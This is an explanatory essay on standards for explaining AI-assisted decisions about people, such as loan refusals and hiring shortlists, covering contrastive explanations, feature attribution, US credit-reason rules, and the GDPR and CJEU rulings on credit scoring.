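# Standards for explaining why an AI system made one decision rather than another

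## What there is to explain when an AI system decides about a person

Banks, employers and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, which job applicants get an interview and which workers lose access to an account. The people affected often want to know why, and legislators increasingly require companies to tell them. A standard for these explanations would specify what the company must tell the person and how others could check whether it is true. The decision here means the outcome for the person, such as being refused a loan, shortlisted for a job or suspended from a platform. An AI model is a program that its developers have fitted to past data so that it turns facts about a person into a score or a category, and it usually supplies only part of the decision.

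People are not expected to explain every decision. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that explanations take time that people could spend on other work. The medical profession asks newly graduated doctors to explain their decisions to senior colleagues but does not ask the same of experienced doctors. According to Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, society demands an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the person who made it, when it would be useful to know about a mistake, and when there is some reason to suspect one. A loan refusal affects the applicant, and the bank can reverse it if it was a mistake. But the applicant sees almost nothing of the process, so it is harder for her to find grounds for suspicion. This is an argument for giving her reasons without first requiring her to show that something went wrong.

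### From Ana's data to the bank's letter

Ana earns €40,000 a year, owes €8,000 and has been in her job for 2 years. She applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's software takes her income in thousands of euros, subtracts 1.5 points for every thousand she owes and adds 4 points for every year in her job. An applicant needs 48 points. Ana gets 40 − 12 + 8 = 36, which is 12 short, and the bank sends her a letter refusing the loan. (Ana, her numbers and the bank's rule are all inventions, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

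Real scorecards can look much like this one. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a 2007 manual for examiners at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, describes lenders adding up points for characteristics such as income, length of employment and time at the current address. To build a scorecard, a modeller normally samples at least 1,000 past accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applicants whom the bank turned away, then uses statistics to find the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad and to set the points. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have behaved, so the modeller has to make assumptions about them.

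The 48 is a cut-off score, which each bank sets according to how much risk it will accept. A bank that wants more customers can lower its cut-off and accept more losses. Had Ana's bank chosen 35, she would have got her loan with the same income, debt and score. Some banks also have a member of staff review applications that score within a certain band. If that band runs from 35 to 48 at Ana's bank, someone read her file, and that person's judgement is part of what there is to explain. If it starts at 40, nobody did.

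Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that explaining a model's prediction and explaining a system's decision are different tasks. Predicting that someone will default is not the same as refusing her credit, since a lender may well accept a risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough. So an account of Ana's score that leaves out the cut-off does not explain the decision she asked about.

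In hiring, the chain of steps is longer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, worked out with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Software extracts information from a CV, converts the text into lists of numbers, compares these with the job description to get a score, and ranks the applicants into a shortlist, from which a recruiter chooses. An error at one step can affect every later step. If the extraction step misses a job on an oddly formatted CV, the applicant scores badly for lack of experience. A recruiter who gives that as the reason explains the score correctly but misstates the applicant's experience.

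### The company that must explain and the company that knows

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and brings it to market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. If Ana's bank bought its scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank wrote the software itself, it is both. The duty to explain tends to fall on the deployer, as it does under the right summarised on the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

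The deployer often lacks the evidence needed to explain a decision. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot observe that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, configuration, thresholds and later processing that shaped a particular result. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. Without version records, nobody can tell which configuration produced a contested outcome.

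In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Brent Mittelstadt treats this as a matter of traceability, arguing that nobody can compute an explanation after the event without the right data. For Ana, that data would be the three figures as the software received them, the version of the rule, the cut-off in force that day and any note a reviewer made. If the bank kept only the word "refused" and has since changed its cut-off, it can still write her a plausible letter but has no way to check whether the letter is right.

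Trade secrecy adds to the problem. In 2007, the FDIC warned its examiners that vendors sometimes refuse to share key formulas and assumptions with the banks that buy their models. Punzi and colleagues find a similar gap in the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build into their own products. The maker of such a model must give the authorities detailed documentation of its design and training, but must give the company that builds on it only a high-level subset. That company remains legally responsible for showing that the finished hiring system complies. Under the Act, the two companies must close the gap by written agreement, which helps buyers with bargaining power but probably few others.

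The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms. Of those using or planning to use AI, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they use, and 34% a complete one. The firms attributed their incomplete understanding largely to third-party models, which made up a third of all uses and 65% of those in human resources. These figures are self-reported and cover every use of AI from cybersecurity to lending, so they are weak evidence about loan refusals in particular. They are also ageing, and the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter of April 2026, promised the next edition of the survey for later that year.

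Only 2% of the uses in that survey involved fully autonomous decision-making. But a human involved in the decision does not necessarily know more than the software company does, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor in the supply chain has a complete picture of how the system works. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, describes finance staff who have to justify an AI system's decisions to customers, and calls such a worker the "explainer-of-record". When the system turned a customer down, one of them wanted to know, "Which levers do I need to pull?" The clerk who takes Ana's call may have the same question.

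### Three questions inside "why was I refused?"

Ana could be asking how the bank's system works. The answer is the rule, which takes income, subtracts one and a half times debt, adds four times years in the job, and compares the result with a cut-off of 48. The rule is the same for every applicant, and researchers call it a global explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues liken it to explaining how to bake a cake, which can be done without referring to any particular cake.

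Ana is more likely to be asking why she got this outcome. That calls for a local explanation: she scored 36, and her short time in the job and her debts kept her below 48. Anyone who has the global explanation of a rule this small can work out the local one, but when a system has hundreds of inputs that affect one another, a description of the whole system may not help an applicant understand her own refusal. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) therefore holds that banks must be able to explain both the scoring algorithm in general and every single credit decision. A letter telling Ana that "we consider income, debts and employment history" is true but doesn't explain her refusal, because the bank could send the same letter to every applicant it refuses.

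Or she may be asking whether the refusal was justified. She may want to know why a year in a job should be worth as much as €4,000 of income, or whether the €8,000 belongs to somebody else with the same name. She can't learn either from the arithmetic. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how a result came about) and the context of justification (what warrants it). In one of his examples, an explanation attributes 40% of a rejection to the applicant's age of 55. The explanation may describe the model accurately, and it gives the applicant an argument to use in court, but further detail about the model won't settle whether counting age is lawful.

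Górski concludes that a right to explanation should include a legal justification, because technical explanations so often give consumers nothing they can use. He is right that a company can formally comply without helping the person understand the decision. But if the two are combined, a bank with a good defence of its lending policy could offer that defence instead of an account of what its software did in Ana's case. She needs that account to judge whether the defence applies to her.

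### Readable models and explanations after the fact

A company can get an answer by using a model that people can read. Ana's rule is one such model, and logistic regression is another for someone with the training. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that weights each input and turns the total into a probability. Mittelstadt notes that a person can hold a whole model in mind only if it is fairly simple, with few inputs and few interactions between them.

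The alternative is post-hoc explanation, in which the company uses a separate method afterwards to account for the output of a model that nobody can read, often called a black box. Some of these methods fit a simpler model that imitates the complicated one. LIME, one of the best known, imitates it only for cases close to the one being explained, so the imitation may be good for applicants like Ana and useless for anyone else. An explanation is called faithful if it matches what the model computed, and post-hoc methods don't guarantee this.

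When a bank chooses a model it cannot read, the usual reason is accuracy, but the evidence that such models are more accurate is weaker than one might expect. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) presents a readable model for a dataset from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, and reports that the data did not seem to require a black box for good performance. The paper leaves open whether the same is true in the rest of finance, and one dataset can't settle that.

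The most common post-hoc method is some form of feature attribution, which lists the features, or inputs, such as income, with a number for how much each contributed to the output. Ana's rule gives her attribution exactly: income 40, debt −12, job 8. Attributions are harder to calculate for a black box. A typical method removes the information in one feature, for instance by replacing its value with a default, and records how much the output changes. When features interact, the result depends on the order in which they are removed, so SHAP, a method based on an idea from game theory, averages over many combinations of features.

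The default value matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns €45,000, owes €6,000 and has 5 years in the job, which makes 56 points. Ana's attribution can then start from zero or from that average:

| Feature | Points counted from zero | Points compared with the average applicant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income | 40 | −5 |
| Debt | −12 | −3 |
| Years in job | 8 | −12 |
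| Total | 36 | −20 (56 − 20 = 36) |

Debt is the only factor that counts against her when the factors are measured from zero, but when she is compared with the average applicant, most of what counts against her is her short time in the job. Both columns are correct, and a letter that gave one without stating its starting point would mislead her.

The cut-off is also missing from both columns, so Ana's attributions would be the same at a bank that used a cut-off of 35 and approved her. Fernández-Loría and colleagues raise this objection to any use of feature weights to explain decisions. A refused applicant who is told that income and loan amount mattered most still cannot tell whether changing one or both of them would have been enough. They add that the methods were never designed to explain decisions. Companies still use them widely. In the survey by the Bank of England and FCA, 72% of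 firms used some measure of feature importance and 64% used SHAP.

### Who reads an explanation

Ana wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and what she could do about the refusal. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, asks for meaningful information about the logic and factors behind a decision, and links that information to redress. Ana also needs to know how to interpret the explanation she gets. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever supplies an explanation should state in plain language what the reader may and may not conclude from it, since its technical meaning is often not the intuitive one.

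The bank uses explanations to find faults. If the job term has started to get good customers rejected, its analysts want attributions for thousands of applicants, in far more detail than Ana could use. A regulator also wants to look at thousands of cases, but to check for consistency, which a single letter cannot show. Doshi-Velez and colleagues list, among the questions an explanation might answer, why two similar-looking people got different results. A court dealing with Ana's complaint needs her case and the records behind it, in a form her side can test. The full formula with its version history would suit the court but probably confuse Ana, and the two sentences that help her would give a regulator almost nothing to check.

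### What "standard" can mean

People use the word "standard" for at least four things, which bind companies to very different degrees. Legal duties are compulsory but broadly worded. The AI Act, for instance, requires "clear and meaningful" explanations but does not prescribe a calculation. Technical standards are detailed specifications from standards bodies and are normally voluntary. In the EU, a harmonised standard is one that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request, to give companies a recognised way to meet a law's requirements. Regulators also issue guidance, such as the FDIC's manual, or the 2020 report in which the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute sorted explanations into six types, including the rationale for a decision, the people responsible for it and the data behind it. Companies also write their own rules, which they are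 free to change. In the British survey, 82% of firms using AI had their own AI framework, principles or guidelines.

There is a large gap between a broad duty and a working procedure. Punzi and colleagues turned seven articles and one annex of the AI Act into 488 questions that a hiring-software team could answer. Even so, most work on standards assumes one company with one system. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds few or no standards for designing traceability and explanation in chains of models that cross company boundaries, and leaves open whether explaining the last model in the chain is enough. If Ana's bank bought its score from one supplier and her debt record from another, it would have to settle that question itself.

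## The question "why this rather than that?"

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" by citing what made the difference between the two. Philosophers call what happened the "fact" and the alternative the questioner has in mind the "foil". In Ana's case, the fact is the bank's refusal. Her foil might be a loan, a loan on worse terms, or the loan the same bank gave to a colleague.

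Different foils call for different answers because any event has many causes. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses the example of a famine in India caused by both a drought and the government's failure to store food. The drought may explain why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the failure to store food may explain why there was one in India rather than in other countries. If the other countries had a drought too, the drought does not explain why the famine happened in India and not in those countries.

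### Lipton's Difference Condition

In 1990, Lipton set out the rule behind such answers, which he called the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the case of Q. His standard example is about two men, Smith and Jones, and paresis, a late complication of syphilis. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he got paresis and Jones did not. If Jones also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis but no longer explains why he got it and Jones did not.

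The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a slightly different test, in which an explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lipton objects that some causes pass this test without explaining why P happened rather than Q. Smith's syphilis could never have given Jones paresis, so it passes even when both men had syphilis.

The same problem would arise at Ana's bank. Her colleague Ben earns €40,000 and owes €8,000, as she does, but he has been in his job for 6 years. He scores 40 − 12 + 24 = 52, and the bank lent to him. Lewis's test would let the bank cite Ana's debt to explain why it turned her down and not him, because her debt lowered her score and could not have lowered his. Lipton's test would not, because Ben owes just as much. The only difference left to cite is how long each has been in the job.

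A bank would need to adapt Lipton's condition before using it. Debts and salaries are amounts, so "the absence of a corresponding event" has to become "a different value of the same input". The bank would also need to decide which absences count. Ana had no guarantor, wealthy relative or lottery win, any of which might have helped her. Lavelle and Botterill (2013), in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, ask why only some absences, out of indefinitely many, belong in an explanation, and answer by amending Lipton's condition. The problem is mild for a scorecard, since only the three inputs could have changed the score. It is worse for a model that processes the full text of a CV, where almost anything the applicant left out might have mattered.

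Lipton concedes that his model works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer to compare it with. The same problem arises with Ana's simplest question, why the bank refused her rather than approving her, because the approval she is asking about never happened.

### One applicant or two

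The computer scientist Tim Miller closed this gap by restating Lipton's idea in structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables, with an equation for each variable that depends on others, so one can change a variable's value and calculate what follows. In Ana's case, the variables are her income, her debt, her years in the job, her score and the decision. One equation gives the score, and another gives the decision by comparing the score with 48.

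Miller defines a contrastive explanation as a pair of different values for each of one or more variables. In each pair, one value helped to cause the fact in the actual situation, and the other helps to cause the foil in a second situation. He distinguishes two kinds of question by what the second situation is.

A counterfactual question is about one case and an outcome that did not happen, so the second situation is imaginary: the same applicant with something altered. "Why was I refused rather than approved?" is a question of this kind. Ana was 12 points short, and she would have had them if she had owed nothing rather than €8,000, earned €52,000 rather than €40,000, or been in her job for 5 years rather than 2. Each of these is a correct answer. (How to compute the smallest such change, and what that assumes, is a subject of its own.)

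A bi-factual question is about two actual cases that came out differently, such as "Why was I refused when my colleague was approved?" If Ana asks this about Ben, the only correct answer is that she has been in her job for 2 years and he has been in his for 6. Her debt, which was a correct answer to the counterfactual question, is a wrong answer here.

The answer changes again if she means another colleague, Carla:

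| Applicant | Income (€ thousand) | Debt (€ thousand) | Years in job | Score | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ana | 40 | 8 | 2 | 36 | Refusal |
| Ben | 40 | 8 | 6 | 52 | Loan |
| Carla | 38 | 2 | 4 | 51 | Loan |

Carla earns less than Ana, which lowers her score by 2 points relative to Ana's, but her smaller debt adds 9 points and her longer time in the job adds 8. Ana would have scored 45 with Carla's debt alone and 44 with Carla's years alone, so neither would have got her the loan. With both she would have scored 53. Lipton leaves open what an explanation has to include when there are several differences, some with opposite effects. For a decision with a cut-off, one answer is that the bank should cite a set of differences that would have been enough together. Telling Ana only that Carla owes less would be accurate but insufficient, because Ana would still have been refused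 with Carla's debt.

Sometimes two applicants have the same figures but get different decisions. Suppose someone with exactly Ana's figures got a loan in the spring, when the cut-off was 35. The correct answer to "why her and not me?" is that the bank has since raised its cut-off. An explanation that varied only Ana's figures would not reveal this.

### When nobody states the foil

People rarely state the foil in ordinary conversation. When somebody asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this story to introduce an experiment on how people work out which foil a questioner has in mind.

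In one study, 200 people read 15 short scenarios, including one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three alternatives, or foils, the questioner had in mind. Other groups judged what was likely to happen next, which alternative was most similar to what had happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. So people seem to pick the foil by thinking about what the questioner would have expected, given what she now knows.

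When a bank refuses someone a loan, the most obvious foil is approval, and a clerk can easily guess that. But if Ana has heard about Ben's loan, her foil may be Ben, and the bank has no way of knowing that she has heard about it.

A chatbot could be worse than a person at inferring the foil, the alternative that someone asking a why-question has in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg gave four language models the same task they had given people. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the most popular human choice in 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two small models agreed in 6 and 5. They suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the scores are out of date, but the advice may still be sound because a stronger model also lacks background that the person asking hasn't given it.

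### More than two outcomes

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that a contrastive explanation and a counterfactual one are hard to tell apart when a decision has only two possible outcomes. The difference becomes clear when there is a third. Suppose Ana's bank also lends at a higher interest rate to anyone who scores at least 42. She is 12 points short of the ordinary loan but only 6 short of the more expensive one. She would have to pay off all €8,000 of her debt to get the ordinary loan, but only €4,000 to get the other. If the bank took "approved" to mean the ordinary loan, its answer would be true but would suggest that she had to pay off twice as much debt as she needed to get any loan.

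*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) proposes a way to explain why a BDI agent took one action rather than another. BDI agents are programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts, including that a colleague was out of her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. If someone asks why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, only two parts remain: it had a card, and it prefers to use its own. When the questioner names no alternative, the method works out the answer for every other action the agent could have taken at that point and combines the answers.

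Ana's bank could do the same and tell her what kept her from getting each of the two loans. This takes a couple of sentences when there are three outcomes, but with dozens of possible interest rates and loan sizes it would take pages, and the answer would lose the brevity that makes contrastive answers attractive.

### When the foil is another person

Rankings are harder to explain than decisions with a fixed cut-off. Suppose Ana applies for a new job, and the employer's software ranks her sixth of 80 applicants and shortlists the top five. Whether she gets an interview depends on who else applied. Her natural foil is the person in fifth place, and a full answer would disclose that person's experience, qualifications or test results.

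Giving only the differences doesn't protect Carla's privacy. If the bank told Ana that Carla owes €6,000 less than she does, Ana could subtract that from her own debt and learn that Carla owes €2,000. Ana knows who Carla is, so leaving out Carla's name would not help either.

What the company should do depends on why Ana is asking. Lipton thinks that people who ask about another person are often asking about themselves. The comparison is a convenient way to ask "what would have had to be different about me?" while holding fixed everything the two people have in common. If that is what Ana wants to know, the company can tell her how much more experience would have put her in fifth place, which requires the other applicant's score but not their CV. The company could also compare her with the average shortlisted applicant, much as US credit rules let lenders compare an applicant with a group.

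But if Ana suspects that the employer favoured someone less qualified, someone has to compare her file with that person's. An average of the shortlisted applicants isn't enough, because it could look reasonable even if one of them shouldn't have been shortlisted. If Ana isn't allowed to see the other file, a regulator, court or auditor has to make the comparison.

### Whether contrast helps people

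Much of the enthusiasm for contrastive explanations in AI goes back to Miller's 2019 survey of how people explain things to one another, which drew on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller found that people's explanations are mostly contrastive, and that people pick out a few causes instead of listing them all. This evidence concerns conversation between people and doesn't show that contrastive explanations from a machine help them. Experiments testing that have had mixed results.

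Buçinca and colleagues asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, such as a retired woman of 62 who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants did five tasks on their own, then 14 with one of four kinds of AI help or with none, then five more on their own to test what they had learned. The simulated AI gave the best answer about 71% of the time. To find a plausible foil, the researchers trained a separate model on ordinary people's choices.

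| Help during the 14 middle tasks | Correct afterwards (adjusted for the first five tasks) |
|---|---:|
| AI's choice contrasted with the one people would probably make | 47% |
| AI's choice contrasted with the participant's own, after she had chosen | 43% |
| AI's choice contrasted with a random exercise | 41% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice, with no contrast | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

The difference between 47% and 39% was statistically significant. The difference between a predicted foil and a random one fell just short of significance, so it is uncertain how much a well-chosen foil adds. Contrastive explanations also did nothing to stop people from following bad advice. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it more than half the time, whichever explanation they received.

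These participants were making decisions and had similar ones to practise for, whereas Ana had a decision made about her. An improvement in choosing exercises is therefore only indirect evidence that a contrastive letter would help her understand a refusal.

Winikoff also tested his explanations on people, using scenarios with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. In the 104 responses he analysed, contrastive explanations produced somewhat more trust than full ones (a median of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot, and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone). But people preferred the contrastive version in only two of the six scenarios. They preferred the full version in two others and had no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff suspects that a badly chosen foil was the cause in one case, where the robot explained why it had used a spatula rather than tossing the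 pancake, an alternative that may not have occurred to anyone. His robots were behaving correctly and deserved trust, so the higher trust is a doubtful reason to use contrastive explanations in lending, where the bank may have made a mistake and not deserve it.

The study closest to Ana's situation is Ahn and Alikhani's *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025). In 2022 they and their colleagues showed each of 698 Americans one of six scenarios, including a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation, and asked them to rank six styles of explanation. Overall, people ranked the complete explanation, which listed every factor, above all the contrastive ones. The exception was the refused loan, for which people preferred a counterfactual explanation and a comparison with somebody who had got the loan.

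That is some evidence for using contrast in decisions like Ana's, but the researchers studied what people liked and did not test whether anyone understood the explanation. In the written comments, 14 people objected to comparisons with others and 13 to comparisons of any kind, while 17 welcomed being compared with people who were typical or similar to them. Some also worried about profiling when an explanation included demographic details.

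### Who chooses the foil

If a standard requires contrastive explanations, it also has to say who chooses the foil. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Which answer is correct depends on the foil.
2. Applicants often leave the foil unstated, and more than one is reasonable.
3. Unless a rule gives the choice to somebody else, the company makes it, because the company writes the letter.
4. A company can choose a foil that keeps an awkward factor out of a true answer.

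It follows that a standard with no rule about foils would let a company hide awkward factors without writing anything false.

Ana's colleagues illustrate the first premise and Willie Sutton the second. The third comes close to describing how letters are written. A bank would dispute the fourth, but it is easy to construct an example. Suppose Ana's bank would rather not discuss how heavily it weights time in the job, perhaps because this counts against people who have taken years off to raise children. It could compare her with Daniel, who differs from her only in income. He also owes €8,000 and has been in his job for 2 years, but he earns €52,000 and scores exactly 48. The bank could then truthfully write that Ana's income was too low compared with that of a successful applicant, without mentioning her time in the job. This example doesn't show that banks actually do this, but a standard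 has to work for companies that would.

Companies can fairly object that they can't know which alternative each person has in mind. A bank that sends thousands of refusals a week can't tell whether an applicant is comparing her result with a colleague's or thinking of a cheaper loan.

Instead of guessing, however, it can let applicants name the foil, as Winikoff recommends, and use a fixed default for those who don't, such as the outcome they applied for. It can also state the foil in the letter, so that readers who had a different one in mind will notice. A default can be useful even if it doesn't match what each person had in mind. In the exercise study, participants learned at least as much from a contrast with a single prediction of what most people would choose as from a contrast with their own choice. That comparison is confounded, because people in the second group saw the AI's explanation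 only after committing to a choice, and they reported feeling less competent and less free.

Letting applicants choose the foil has limits. Some will name a person whose data the bank can't disclose, and some will submit many foils to work out the whole scoring rule. A bank could reasonably refuse the first kind of request and limit how many foils each applicant can submit. Applicants also can't name an outcome they have never heard of. If Ana doesn't know that her bank makes loans at a higher rate, she won't ask why it didn't offer her one, so the letter would have to list the outcomes that were open to her.

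## What the law already requires companies to say

American credit law lets a lender choose between two comparisons when explaining a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, narrows these to the "principal" reasons. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, while the AI Act entitles them to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken". These phrases differ in meaning, so a letter that satisfies one requirement can fail another.

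### Principal reasons

Regulation B covers refusals of credit by people as well as by software. If it applied to Ana's loan, the bank would have 30 days after receiving her complete application to tell her its decision, and it would have to give its specific reasons or tell her that she could ask for them. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), the bank could not simply say that she failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. A letter that said only "you scored 36 and needed 48" would break the rule.

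The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency for consumer finance, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. It must name the real factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see how that factor relates to creditworthiness. But it doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

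So "length of employment" would be a lawful reason to give Ana for refusing her application. She would know which part of the application had counted against her, but not how much longer she would have had to stay in her job to be approved.

The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgement. The reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If her score falls in a grey band and a member of staff then reviews the file and refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. At a bank that reviews scores between 35 and 48, Ana's letter would have to cover both the points she lost and the reviewer's objections.

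### Two lawful comparisons

A lender with a scoring system still has to work out which factors were the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The first method uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average among all applicants. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to either.

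These two methods can give different answers. Suppose the bank's records show the following averages (new figures, which replace the average applicant assumed earlier for feature attribution):

| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana's points | 40 | −12 | 8 | 36 |
| Average just above the pass mark | 45 | −9 | 14 | 50 |
| Ana's shortfall | 5 | 3 | **6** | 14 |
| Average of all applicants | 52 | −6 | 10 | 56 |
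| Ana's shortfall | **12** | 6 | 2 | 20 |

Ana falls furthest short on job tenure when compared with people who only just got a loan, but on income when compared with everyone who applied. Her job tenure matters least in the second comparison, so a bank that wanted to play it down could use that comparison and still comply with the rule. The Act also protects lenders who follow an official interpretation in good faith, so a bank that uses either method is fairly well protected.

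The first comparison is probably more useful to Ana, since it shows how she differs from people close to the cutoff. Neither comparison shows what would have been enough to reach it. She needed 12 more points, and making up her whole 6-point shortfall in job tenure would have raised her score only to 42.

With only three factors, the bank could avoid the problem by listing them all, but when a scorecard has 40 factors, the choice of group helps determine which four the applicant hears about. The commentary does not expressly require a lender to use the same group for every applicant.

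### The circulars that the CFPB withdrew

The CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. In the first, from 2022, it stated that a lender can't excuse missing or vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders against picking the closest reason from the CFPB's sample form when the real reason was something else. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

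The Act, the regulation and the commentary on reasons remain in force despite the withdrawal of the circulars. The commentary requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons and makes no exception for models that are hard to understand, so much of what the circulars said still follows from the existing rules. But lenders no longer have the agency's statement of how it applies those rules to AI, and they may reasonably guess that it is less interested in enforcing them.

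### The logic involved

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It permits them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. For these decisions, Article 15 lets the person ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Regulation B's requirements, by contrast, are the same whether or not the lender used a computer.

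Companies might try to avoid Article 22 by having a human approve the automated decision. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that European data protection authorities require the human's involvement to be meaningful, so a clerk who approves every score doesn't take the decision outside the article. Buying scores from a credit agency created another possible way around it, because the agency could say it had only calculated a number and the bank could say it didn't know how the number was calculated.

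The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, addressed this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a lender had refused credit to a consumer because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the consumer wanted to know the logic behind the score. The Court ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. If Ana's 36 points came from an agency and her bank refused her because of them, the agency owes her an explanation.

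The CJEU considered what that explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

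The Court held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. If the agency's real calculation differed from the one it had described to CK, it had to explain the difference.

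An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed a more demanding list, which included the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To allow her score to be checked, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after it. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's proposal as the standard. It treated explanation mainly as a way to help people contest decisions, which may require a shorter document than an expert would need to verify the score.

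Ana's rule has three terms, so her bank could probably comply by printing the rule next to her figures. Stating only "length of employment" would satisfy Regulation B, but it would not be enough here because it leaves out how the bank used her data.

The Court also said that, in a case like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Ana's bank, for example, could write that 5 years in her job would have been enough. The Court allowed this kind of explanation but did not require it, and it gave no rule for choosing between the explanation about Ana's job and equally correct ones about her income and debt.

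### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it had no duty to tell CK more because of a protected trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument because, as a rule, it excluded access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, since a member state can't decide in advance how to resolve every conflict between access and secrecy.

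A company that claims secrecy must give the information it says is protected to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as a comparison of Ana with Carla might.

Trade secrecy is still a defence, but a company can no longer decide for itself whether it applies. The procedure only helps people who complain, and Ana might learn less than the judge does. Regulation B hardly needs such a procedure, because naming four factors without their weights reveals almost nothing about a scoring system.

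### How national courts have applied the judgments

Within weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services firms about the new judgment. A ruling in a parallel case followed on 28 May 2025. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that Austria's Federal Administrative Court had suspended the case to wait for the CJEU. The complainant asked a credit agency for information in 2018, and the agency replied in three pages that it made no automated decisions. During the proceedings, it emerged that the agency had given other companies a score for him indicating "very good creditworthiness".

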